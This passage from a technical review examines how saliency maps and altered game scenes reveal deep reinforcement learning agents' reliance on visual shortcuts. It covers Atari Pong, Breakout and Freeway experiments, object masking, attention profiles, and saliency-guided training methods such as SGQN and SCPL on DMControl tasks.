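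In Pong, five of the six algorithms did very badly when the opponent stopped, but IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. The results for C51, a relative of DQN, conflict. Its score fell from 5 to −13 in the 2025 HackAtari tests, but only from 20.8 to 18.0 in the object-centric attention study. Both papers used C51 agents from the same public collection. In the HackAtari tests, the console repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, and the other study turned this off. Random repeats could explain C51's lower HackAtari score in ordinary Pong, but it is not clear why they would make the agent depend more on the opponent. The claim that deep agents rely on such shortcuts "regardless of the algorithm" is stronger than these results allow.

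### Hiding everything except the objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the image and the convolutional network. Their method, OCCAM (object-centric attention via masking), finds a rectangle around each object and hides the rest of the screen. They tested four versions:

- **Object masks** keep the original pixels inside each rectangle.
- **Binary masks** fill every rectangle with the same value.
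- **Class masks** give each type of object its own shade.
- **Planes** put each type of object in a separate image.

They trained PPO agents on the original games with each kind of input and then changed the games:

| Game and change | Greyscale pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red and blue boxers | 96.3 → −2.4 | 97.1 → 76.8 | 98.6 → 96.2 | 97.4 → 96.9 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
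| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 271 → 289 | 380 → 374 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.8 → 23.1 | 33.1 → 22.4 | 33.0 → 33.4 | 32.4 → 32.6 | 33.2 → 33.3 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31.8 → 7.3 | 33.1 → 0 | 33.0 → 0 | 32.4 → 5.1 | 33.2 → 7.8 |
| Pong, opponent stops | 21 → −4.4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11.3 | 21 → 8.3 | 21 → 12.4 |
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 8,160 → 2,833 | 7,954 → 2,932 |

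Binary masks, class masks and planes almost eliminated the effect of recolouring because they discard the objects' shades. Object masks keep those shades and reduced the effect less. With black cars in Freeway, they did no better than ordinary pixels. If the mask fills the hidden area with black, the cars would be invisible against it.

Changing how an object looks can still lower an agent's score. When HackAtari replaced the enemies in Amidar with pigs, the agent with binary masks was unaffected, but the score of the agent with planes fell from 526 to 108. The extractor may have put the pigs in a plane that was always empty during training.

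The Pong results are harder to explain. All four masks leave the opponent visible because it is an object, so the agent could still follow it. Yet the masked agents did much better than the pixel agent when the opponent stopped, and all of them scored 21 when it was invisible. The paper attributes this to the masks together with the convolutional filters, which respond to nearby pixels and so favour the ball as it meets the agent's own paddle. But the pixel agent has such filters too, so the filters alone cannot explain the difference. Hiding the court might also make the small ball stand out more. Researchers could test this by recolouring the court and leaving everything else visible.

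The gain was not reliable either. With a stopped opponent, the uncertainty range was −2 to 20 for binary masks and −1 to 20 for planes. An agent that received the objects' properties as a list of numbers scored −21. Extracting the objects therefore does not prevent the shortcut unless someone also deletes the opponent, as Delfosse and colleagues did.

Masking did not help with the stopped cars in Freeway, and in River Raid it made the agents more fragile. The masks hide the river, but the agents still scored about 8,000 in the original game, apparently because they had learned the river's course by playing. When the researchers made the river straight, the masked agents lost almost two-thirds of their score, while the pixel agent, which could see the banks, lost about 15%.

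## Recoloured Breakout bricks and swapped Pong balls

The maps of the Pong agents marked the ball and both paddles, but a viewer could not tell how much each object mattered. Charlotte Beylier and four colleagues quantify this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025, revised 2026). They add up the saliency on each object and track the totals through training, then change the game to test whether the totals predict how the agent plays.

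### From a saliency map to a profile

The researchers label the objects in a set of frames in advance. In Breakout these are the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score. They then apply layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in two stages and add up the results:

1. Divide the network's output among the 512 units of the last hidden layer, and keep the units with the largest shares.
2. For each unit kept, divide its activity backwards among the pixels of the frame.
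3. Add up the relevance of the pixels that belong to each object.
4. Weight each unit's totals by its relevance to the output, add them over the units, and average over the frames.

For a single frame, the total for an object o is

h(o) = Σₖ Rₖ × (sum of rₖ(p) over the pixels p in o)

where Rₖ is the relevance of unit k to the output and rₖ(p) is the relevance of pixel p to unit k. The agent's profile gives each object's share of the total. The paper calls these shares "attention", although the networks have no attention layer.

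Adding up pixels favours large objects. An earlier form of the method, from Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, took the average over an object's pixels instead. The choice can reverse a ranking, as these invented numbers show:

| Object | Pixels | Relevance per pixel | Share if summed | Share if averaged |
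|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks | 1,000 | 0.03 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Ball | 4 | 5 | 40% | 99.4% |

A large share for a large object therefore means little unless another agent has a much smaller share for the same object in the same frames.

The labels also limit the profile, because an object without a label gets no share, however much the agent relies on it. The level of detail can also change the ranking. If the bricks have 60% and the ball 30%, labelling the six rows of bricks separately would give each row about 10% and put the ball first. The researchers tested how labelling errors affected one agent's profile in a simulated driving task, using 100 frames labelled at four levels of detail. Deleting labels at random changed the profile most when objects were labelled coarsely, and swapping labels changed it most at the finest level.

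A profile doesn't show how the agent combines objects, either. The 2024 paper partly addressed this with a second measure, which records which combination of objects each unit in the last hidden layer responds to. In trained Pong agents, units commonly responded to the ball alone or to the ball and one paddle. But a unit that responds to both may be computing the distance between them, their relative speed or something else.

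### Separating what the agent learned from what the image contains

The researchers compute the profiles from a fixed set of 50 frames to limit the effect of method artefacts. The bricks then have the same size and shade for every agent, so a difference between two profiles must come from the networks. Fixed frames also help with agents that play badly. For example, a Space Invaders agent that never shoots would not produce the frames needed to measure its response to shots. When the researchers instead collected new Breakout frames at each measurement, some shares changed in the middle of training, but the final profiles were much the same.

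Following an agent from the start of training provides another check, because an untrained network has learned nothing about the game. In a version of Pong with a ball twice the normal size, the ball already had a much larger share of the relevance before training than in the normal game, so that increase must be an effect of size. During training, the paddles lost relevance, whereas in the normal game they gained slightly, so the larger ball probably changed the agents' strategy as well. The evidence for a change in strategy is limited, because there were only three agents for each ball size.

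The LRP rules themselves treat brightness differently. In the 2024 paper, a pixel's share depended on its brightness multiplied by its weight, so a black pixel always scored zero, as it does in integrated gradients with a black baseline. The later paper uses the squared weights alone for the first layer. Suppose a filter gives equal positive weight to two pixels with brightnesses of 200 and 50:

- The older rule gives them 80% and 20% of the relevance.
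- The newer rule gives them 50% each.

This removes the dependence on brightness only in the final step back to the pixels. Higher layers still divide relevance by how active each unit is, and a high-contrast object may activate more units. The rule in those layers also counts only positive contributions, so a unit that affects the output only by suppressing other units gets no relevance.

The researchers repeated the main analyses with plain gradients, a perturbation method and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of a frame. LRP placed the most relevance on the labelled objects in their Pong games, while each of the other methods placed more than 60% on the background. The researchers treat this as a reason to prefer LRP, but it is a weak one because a map can be neat without being faithful to the network. Agreement between methods with such different maps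 would still be useful evidence.

### The brick-recolouring test

The Breakout experiment compared four algorithms: DQN, A2C, PPO and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of only the average. All used the same convolutional layers and last hidden layer, and received stacks of four greyscale frames. The researchers trained ten agents with each algorithm.

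Early in training, the four kinds of agent developed in a similar way. The bricks and the score lost relevance while the ball and the paddle gained it, and this happened before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Later, the bricks regained a large share in DQN and QR-DQN agents but not in the others. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks, the displayed score or the walls around the playing area:

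| Algorithm | Usual score | Share on bricks | Bricks recoloured | Score or walls recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | About 200 | About 60% | Lost nearly all reward | Little or no effect |
| QR-DQN | About 400 | About 60% | Lost nearly all reward | Little or no effect |
| A2C | About 400 | About 20% | Almost no effect | Little or no effect |
| PPO | About 400 | About 20% | Almost no effect | Little or no effect |

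QR-DQN, A2C and PPO scored about the same in the ordinary game, but their profiles showed the difference. Unlike most of the published claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey, the claim based on these profiles came with an experiment.

The A2C and PPO agents are the most useful controls. They saw the same recoloured bricks through the same kind of network and kept playing, so recolouring alone was not enough to ruin an agent's play. The score display is a weaker control because it covers far fewer pixels than the bricks. The walls were not labelled, so the profile contained no prediction about them.

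Because the input is greyscale, the test changed the bricks' luminance, not their hue. The bricks' positions and the best way to play stayed the same. It may be sensible for DQN to rely on the bricks, since they affect the ball's path and the points still available, but its reliance on their shade is a colour confound.

Foley and colleagues' PPO agent scored well despite its poor aim, so a DQN agent that only aimed badly at the recoloured bricks should have scored well too. To lose almost all of its score, an agent has to stop returning the ball. The shade of the bricks must therefore affect how a DQN agent moves its paddle, even though the ball and paddle still look the same.

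One possible reason is that DQN outputs Q-values, which estimate future reward, and the remaining bricks are a good indicator of that reward. If recolouring disturbs all the Q-values by slightly different amounts, the errors could easily exceed the small gaps between the Q-values of different actions. An A2C or PPO agent chooses its moves from separate policy outputs, which need not contain the state value.

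This difference may also account for part of the gap between 60% and 20%, because the profiles explain Q-values for one pair of algorithms and a policy for the other. Profiles of DQN's advantages, or of A2C's state value, would allow a fairer comparison. The recolouring result doesn't depend on this difference, since it is based on reward.

In a check with five agents per algorithm, the other saliency methods also gave the bricks a large share of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN agents. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more relevance in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did, possibly because saliency from the ball or the score spread into the area of the bricks. A user with only a SmoothGrad map might therefore have expected A2C and PPO to be more fragile than they were.

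### Changing DQN's memory

The results provide little evidence for a general link between relevance and robustness because the four algorithms fall into two pairs. DQN and QR-DQN differ from A2C and PPO in their outputs, learning rates and the data they learn from, and any of these differences could explain both results.

In an experiment added to the revised paper, the researchers trained DQN agents with replay buffers of different sizes. A DQN agent stores its experience in this buffer and learns from random samples of it, including moments from when it played worse, while A2C and PPO learn only from recent play. Shrinking the buffer limits it to more recent experience, which makes DQN's training data more like A2C's.

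The bricks' share was about 25% with small buffers and rose to as much as 60% with buffers of 100,000 or 1,000,000 steps. Agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, even at similar scores.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison between algorithms, because the output is Q-values in every case. It also shows that using Q-values does not inevitably give the bricks a large share. But the buffer could still affect relevance and robustness separately, and its effect was less clear for QR-DQN. Something else must contribute to QR-DQN's sensitivity to the bricks.

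The results also do not show that A2C and PPO are robust to visual changes in general. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) trained Breakout agents to more than 400 points with A3C, a close relative of A2C. On altered versions of the game with the same dynamics, the agents scored at most 3. In other recolouring experiments, PPO agents kept their scores when the bricks turned red but failed when the ball and paddle did. This is consistent with a profile in which the bricks have a small share and the ball and paddle have larger ones, but nobody measured those agents' profiles.

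Blüml and colleagues concluded from their Atari variations that a network's design affects its ability to adapt more than the learning algorithm does. Beylier and colleagues kept the hidden layers the same and found a large difference between algorithms. These findings are compatible because Blüml and colleagues averaged over about 30 changes in 17 games, while the brick test covers one kind of change in one game.

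### Pong with a second ball

To control the rewards as well as the picture, the researchers wrote their own version of Pong with up to two balls. The opponent's paddle always follows the first ball. There are three versions:

| Version | First ball | Second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Single | +1 for getting it past the opponent, −1 for missing it | None |
| Distractor | Same | Moves like the first ball but earns nothing |
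| Dual | Same | +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it; passes through the opponent's paddle |

In the distractor version, the first ball had the larger share of relevance, but the second ball also had a substantial share. In the dual version, the second ball had the larger share. It is the easier source of points because the agent only has to hit it, not beat the opponent with it. The profiles of 50 agents from each version separated almost completely, with a score of 0.97 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation).

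The researchers then used a choice test to check whether these shares matched the agents' behaviour. They generated 100 pairs of paths on which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, more than a paddle's length apart, so the agent could hit only one. They ran 20 agents from each version. The agents more often hit the ball with the larger share.

Agents from the distractor version still hit the worthless second ball in some trials, even though they had to let the first ball pass and lose a point to do so. The remaining relevance on the second ball was therefore not just an artefact of the saliency method.

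Why the agents hit it is less certain. Beylier and colleagues describe the second ball as an irrelevant cue that still shaped the agents' choices. But the agents may also have mistaken it for the first ball. The first ball is a light grey, (236, 236, 236), and the second is yellow, (255, 255, 0). The game converts both to greyscale before the agent receives them:

- first ball: 236
- second ball: 0.299 × 255 + 0.587 × 255 = 226

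To the agents, the white and yellow balls are nearly the same shade, differing by only 10 levels out of 255. Repeating the experiment with one light ball and one much darker ball would show whether the agents kept hitting the second one when they could easily tell the two apart.

### What the colour swap rules out

The researchers also swapped the balls' colours and trained 20 new agents on each version. In the resulting profiles, distractor agents still gave the larger share to the first ball, and dual agents to the second. The researchers concluded that the agents' choices reflected what they had learned about the balls rather than "low-level cues".

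The larger share stayed with the same ball when the colours were swapped, which rules out the explanation that the saliency method or the training procedure always favoured the lighter ball. But the two shades differ by only 10 grey levels, so the result excludes only a bias that such a small difference could produce. It provides no evidence about hue, because these agents never receive it.

The swap also cannot show whether a trained agent recognises the rewarded ball by its shade. An agent trained with the original colours could learn to follow the lighter ball, and one trained with the swapped colours the darker ball, and both would give the first ball the larger share. To test this, the researchers would have to swap the colours after training and repeat the choice test. The published colour-swap results are profiles, so they also don't directly establish that the agents' choices stayed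 the same.

Besides the shade, the agents had other cues for telling the balls apart. In the dual version, only the second ball passes through the opponent's paddle. In the distractor version, both balls move by the same rules, but the opponent's paddle stays level with the first, so an agent could identify the rewarded ball as the one the opponent follows. Separating this cue from the shade would require all four combinations of ball colours (original or swapped) and the ball the opponent follows (first or second).

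Research on simulated computer users suggests that movement can make shade less important. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) trained 247 agents to control a simulated arm and point at a target or follow it as it moved. The agents received greyscale images, some with a distractor of the same shape as the target. When the distractor stood still in the pointing task, only its shade distinguished it from the target, and agents succeeded less often as the two shades became more similar. When the distractor moved, its shade made almost no difference to their success. The Pong agents could likewise have learned to tell the balls apart by their movement. If so, they hardly needed the cue that the swap tested.

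Selder and colleagues also changed the shades after training. Agents performed best when the order of brightness stayed the same, for example when an object darker than the background remained darker. Swapping the colours of two Pong balls after training would reverse which ball is brighter, so it would be a harder test than changing both shades in the same direction.

The agents trained on a black target against a black background performed best in training but were the least robust to other shades. A black object on black should be invisible, so the images may have contained some other cue, such as a highlight on the object's surface. The exact success rates are somewhat uncertain because the researchers tested each agent on only 20 pointing trials and trained most configurations with a single random seed.

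### When the displayed score changes the choice of ball

In the 2024 study, the displayed scores had more relevance in the profiles of dual-version agents than in those of other agents, so Beylier and colleagues changed the digits directly. They repeated the choice test for each of 50 agents with all 861 combinations of an opponent's score from 0 to 20 and an agent's score from 0 to 40, using the same 100 pairs of paths for each combination.

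The digits influenced which ball the agents hit, but agents trained on the same task followed different rules, as the maze agents had. One group mostly chose the first ball until their own displayed score approached 40, then tended to choose the second. Another group's preference depended on whether the opponent's score was above or below 10.

The game ends when the agent reaches 41 points, so a displayed score near 40 could reasonably affect its choice. A switch when the opponent reaches 10 is harder to justify. The researchers rescaled each agent's results before grouping them, so the results show the direction of the influence but not how many choices it changed.

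In the later study, other saliency methods gave the agent's score more relevance than LRP did. The researchers suggest that some of this relevance belonged to the agent's paddle, which can move close to the digits at the top of the screen. Less precise maps would then assign part of the paddle's saliency to the score. Changing the digits avoids this problem because the paddle stays where it is.

### Moving the buttons

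The same approach can compare different senses. In another experiment, PPO agents controlled a simulated human arm and had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched the colour on a display. They received images and proprioception, which is information about the body, such as joint angles. When the buttons were in fixed places, proprioception had more relevance than vision. An agent could check the colour on the display and then reach for a remembered position without seeing the button.

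The researchers trained other agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 centimetres. After 50 million steps, the buttons had a larger share of relevance in these agents than in those trained with fixed buttons. With ten agents in each group, the difference was about 1.3 standard deviations (p = 0.009). Moving the buttons broke the link between the positions of the arm and the buttons, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

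But the agents with moving buttons performed far worse, with an average training score of −4.5 against 76.4. They mostly had not learned their task, while the other agents had, and this could partly explain the difference in relevance. Gradient maps also gave the moving buttons a larger average share, but the statistical test was inconclusive. Moving the buttons after training and checking whether the arm still reached for the old places would test more directly whether the first group relied on remembered positions.

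## Randomised colours and video backgrounds with known task pixels

Beylier and colleagues had to label the objects in every frame before they could add up the saliency on each one. A robot simulator can produce such labels automatically, because it draws each pixel from a model of the scene and can record which pixels belong to the robot. Researchers can then score a saliency map against a true mask. They can also change the colours or the background without changing the physics, and measure how much reward the agent loses.

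### Five tasks in a changed scene

Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which builds on DeepMind's suite of simulated control tasks. In its five tasks, a walker has to stand or walk, a cart swings up a pole, a cup catches a ball and a finger spins an object. The agent trains in one plain scene, and the tests then change what it looks like:

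- **Colour easy and colour hard** randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the robot.
- **Video easy** replaces only the sky with a natural video.
- **Video hard** replaces the whole background, including the floor and the shadows.

Unlike the Atari agents, which receive greyscale frames, these agents receive three colour frames at a time, so hue can affect them. The results below are returns (the total reward over an episode of 1,000 time steps), with a maximum of about 1,000.

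Hansen and Wang observed that earlier methods tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in training but be missing in the test. They suspect this is the observational overfitting that Song and colleagues described in Sonic.

In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) varied colours and backgrounds separately and in graded amounts. Agents trained in plain scenes handled new colours much better than new backgrounds. The best methods lost half their score only when each colour channel could shift by up to 60% of its range, whereas blending in less than 10% of a video background also halved their scores.

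### Training an agent on its own saliency map

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, made the saliency map part of training. They applied their method, SGQN, to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns Q-values and a separate policy for continuous actions such as the force on a joint. Training adds four steps:

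1. **Draw a map.** The method computes how each pixel affects the Q-value of an action, using guided backpropagation. This resembles a Jacobian map but discards negative values on the way back through the network.
2. **Turn it into a mask.** The mask keeps the pixels with the highest values and blacks out the others. It keeps the top 5% in three tasks and the top 2% in the two with smaller objects. On an 84 × 84 frame, 5% is about 353 pixels.
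3. **Compare the Q-values.** A consistency loss penalises the network if the masked image gives a different Q-value from the full one.
4. **Predict the mask.** On every second update, the method blends the frame with an unrelated photograph. An extra part of the network has to predict the original frame's mask from the blend, which trains the layers that extract features from the image.

For a frame s, an action a and a mask M, the consistency loss is the average of

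(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

If the full frame gives 80 and the masked frame 74, the penalty is 36 times a fixed weight. Training adds this penalty to the usual error in the Q-values.

None of these steps tells the agent which pixels belong to the robot. The mask comes from whatever the network already uses, so the consistency loss can strengthen a bad habit as well as a good one. Suppose the robot and its shadow both reveal a quantity x, and the network estimates x as a weighted sum of the two. As in Song and colleagues' control problem, many weights are perfect in training, here any that add up to 1. If the mask keeps only the feature with the larger weight, the loss pushes the other weight to zero:

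| Starting weights (robot, shadow) | Mask keeps | Final weights | Estimate without the shadow, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | Robot | 1, 0 | 0.6x → x |
| 0.4, 0.6 | Shadow | 0, 1 | 0.4x → 0 |

Both agents end up with tidier saliency maps, but only the first performs better when the shadow disappears. Predicting the mask would not correct the second agent, because that agent would learn to find the shadow in the blended image.

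Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency loss assumes reasonably good initial maps. They argue that an untrained network's mask scatters its pixels across the frame, which usually preserves enough information to learn the right Q-values. A poor first mask therefore need not prevent learning, but this doesn't explain why the agent should end up relying on the robot.

### What the returns show

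In practice, SGQN did well on the video tests. Bertoin and colleagues trained agents with each part of the method separately and averaged the returns over the five tasks:

| Training method | Plain scene | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SAC with both (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

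SAC scored poorly even in the plain scene, so its low scores elsewhere are partly due to weak learning. The last two rows make a fairer comparison because those agents did equally well in training. Adding the consistency loss to mask prediction doubled the return on video hard. This is strong evidence that the full method made agents less dependent on the background, at least in these tasks.

The evidence on colour is weaker. Bertoin and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm, then changed the colours and textures of the table and background. When the arm had to reach a red disc, SGQN averaged 24.9 across three new scenes, while the next-best method averaged −6.1. When it had to put a peg in a box, SGQN fell from 183.9 in training to −72.0 in one scene, the worst result of the four methods.

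SGQN has also scored lower than SVEA, an earlier method that learns Q-values from original and altered images without using saliency. In *Focus On What Matters* (2024), SGQN scored 636 on the cart-and-pole task with colour hard, and SVEA scored 752. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sun, Tu and colleagues report 806 for SGQN and 837 for SVEA on the same test. SGQN's score differs by 170 points between the papers, so small differences between methods mean little unless the same researchers ran both.

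Later studies, including *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), still use SGQN as a comparison. Its ranking depends on the task. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026), the paper's method scored 971 to SGQN's 870 on the standing task in the "video hard" setting, but 490 to SGQN's 710 on the finger-spinning task.

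### SCPL: keeping the map and the actions steady

Sun and colleagues noticed that SGQN's maps often covered the right regions in the plain scene but drifted when the background changed. Their method, SCPL, therefore draws masks for both the original image and an altered copy. It combines three kinds of loss:

- **Value consistency.** The network must give both images the same correct Q-value, and each image must keep its Q-value when only its own salient pixels remain.
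- **Dynamics.** From either image and the chosen action, the network must predict the reward and the features of the next image.
- **Policy consistency.** The agent should choose actions with the same probabilities for both images. The loss measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SARFA also uses.

Sun and colleagues support the last loss with a theorem that a change of scene can reduce the return by at most a constant times the largest divergence in any state. The proof counts the chance of a different action twice, and the bound fails for small changes. Suppose one action always earns a reward of 1 on the next step and the other earns 0, and each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%. If the new scene shifts the chance of the better action from 50% to 49.9%, the return falls by about 0.099, but the theorem allows a drop of only about 0.020. A bound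 that uses the square root of the divergence is valid, so keeping the policy steady is still a sensible aim.

In the video-hard test, value consistency alone raised SAC's average from 145 to 733. Adding policy consistency raised it to 819, and then adding the dynamics loss raised it to 853. Value consistency includes training on altered images as well as the saliency masks, so the first gain is not due to saliency alone. In the colour-hard test, the dynamics loss alone, which uses no saliency map, did slightly better than value consistency alone (825 against 808).

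SCPL scores 930 on colour hard in the main results, against 895 for SVEA. Sun and colleagues trained the agents for this test on images with randomly altered colours, and those for the video tests on images blended with photographs. In their ablation study, SCPL scores 893 on colour hard and its video results are identical to the main ones, so the study probably used the agents trained on blended images. The choice of training images may therefore explain SCPL's advantage over SVEA on colour.

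### Scoring the maps against a mask

Bertoin and colleagues judged their saliency maps by eye, whereas Sun and colleagues scored theirs against the task-relevant pixels in the five video-hard tasks. Sun and colleagues' two main measures were AUC and F1. AUC, as in the chess puzzles, measures how often a map ranks a task pixel above a background pixel. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked pixels that belong to the task) and recall (the share of task pixels that are marked).

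| Method | AUC | F1 | Return, video hard | Return, colour hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 0.833 | 0.462 | 467 | 895 |
| SGQN | 0.862 | 0.463 | 747 | 870 |
| SCPL | 0.908 | 0.566 | 853 | 930 |

SCPL is best on every measure, but the mask scores poorly predict the performance of the other two methods. SVEA and SGQN have almost the same F1, yet SGQN earned 60% more on video hard. SGQN has the higher AUC but did slightly worse on colour hard. Three methods are also too few to establish a general relationship between mask scores and performance.

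The returns and mask scores may come from different agents. SGQN's video returns and their standard deviations are identical to those in Bertoin and colleagues' paper, so Sun and colleagues probably copied them, but they must have had their own trained SGQN agents to draw the maps.

The paper does not explain how the researchers made the true masks. It also reports pixel accuracy (0.932 for SGQN), which is hard to interpret because most of a frame is background. For example, if the robot fills 7% of the frame, a map that marks nothing is 93% accurate.

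F1 depends on how much of the frame a map marks. If the robot fills 10% of the frame and the map marks 5%, the best possible F1 is 0.67, even if every marked pixel is on the robot. SCPL trained with masks that kept 10% of the pixels in the walker tasks, whereas SGQN's original masks kept 5%.

### A tidy map can hide reliance on the background

SCPL trains agents to produce a certain kind of map, so a good score on that kind of map is weak evidence of how they make decisions. Bertoin and colleagues recognised this problem with SGQN and cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also drew maps with two methods they had not used in training, one of which covers parts of the image. These maps still mostly highlighted the robot, but Bertoin and colleagues showed them for only two tasks and did not score them.

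Derivatives reflect only tiny changes to the input, so a derivative map can miss an agent's dependence on the background. Suppose an agent acts well when the background's average brightness is below 0.5 and badly when it is above. The training background has a brightness of 0.2 and the test video has a brightness of 0.8. The derivatives for the background are zero in both scenes, so the map can match the robot perfectly even though the new background makes the agent act badly and lowers its return.

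*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested the link between tidy saliency maps and generalisation in chest X-ray classifiers. In one experiment, 90% of the training images with pneumonia came from one X-ray view, and the test images reversed this pattern. Some training methods used boxes that marked the diseased areas. GradMask penalised derivatives outside the boxes, while ActDiff scrambled the pixels outside them and required the network's features to stay the same. ActDiff is similar to SGQN's consistency loss, but it uses a mask drawn by people.

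The researchers measured how well the maps matched the boxes by dividing the area of overlap by the total area that either covered. The classification AUC measures how well the network separated healthy from sick patients, with 0.5 for guessing:

| Training | Overlap of map and boxes | Classification AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| GradMask | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| ActDiff | 0.08 | 0.68 |

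GradMask had the best maps but classified no better than guessing. ActDiff generalised best, although its maps matched the boxes slightly less well than those from ordinary training. In an artificial task with a small, separate confounder, better maps were associated with better generalisation. The X-ray results come from small datasets with extreme changes between training and test, and they may not apply to robot control. They do show that better maps can occur without better generalisation, even when the training method uses a human mask.

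### What a robot mask leaves out

A mask of the robot weights all its pixels equally, but the reward may depend on only a few of them. Suppose the cup in the ball-catching task covers 80 pixels and the ball 20. A map that marks only the cup has an F1 of 0.89. A map that marks the ball and half the cup has a lower F1, 0.75, even though an agent that ignores the ball can hardly learn to catch it.

Pixels outside the robot can also matter to the task. Stone and colleagues left the floor visible in their walking tasks because they considered it relevant. With a robot-only mask, saliency on the floor would count as an error, even if the agent used the floor to judge the walker's height.

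A mask also marks where the agent should look, but not which property of the object it should use. An agent that recognises the walker only by its original colour could have a perfect mask score and still fail when the walker changes colour. The colour tests can expose this, but they recolour the robot, the floor and the background together. A researcher would have to recolour them one at a time to find the cause of a failure.

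*Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) uses masks to train agents instead of scoring them. The agent's world model learns to reconstruct only the task-relevant part of each image. Where the simulator provides no masks, a segmentation model adapted with a few labelled examples can estimate them. As with the object masks in Pong, someone still has to decide what counts as relevant.

The return is also an imperfect test of whether an agent relies on the background. A video may lower the return by making the robot hard to see, even if the agent never used the old background. The return can stay steady because the agent ignores the whole image. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that policies for some simulated robots ignored the image completely and repeated a learned pattern of movement. Running such an agent on a blank screen would show whether it was using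 the image at all.
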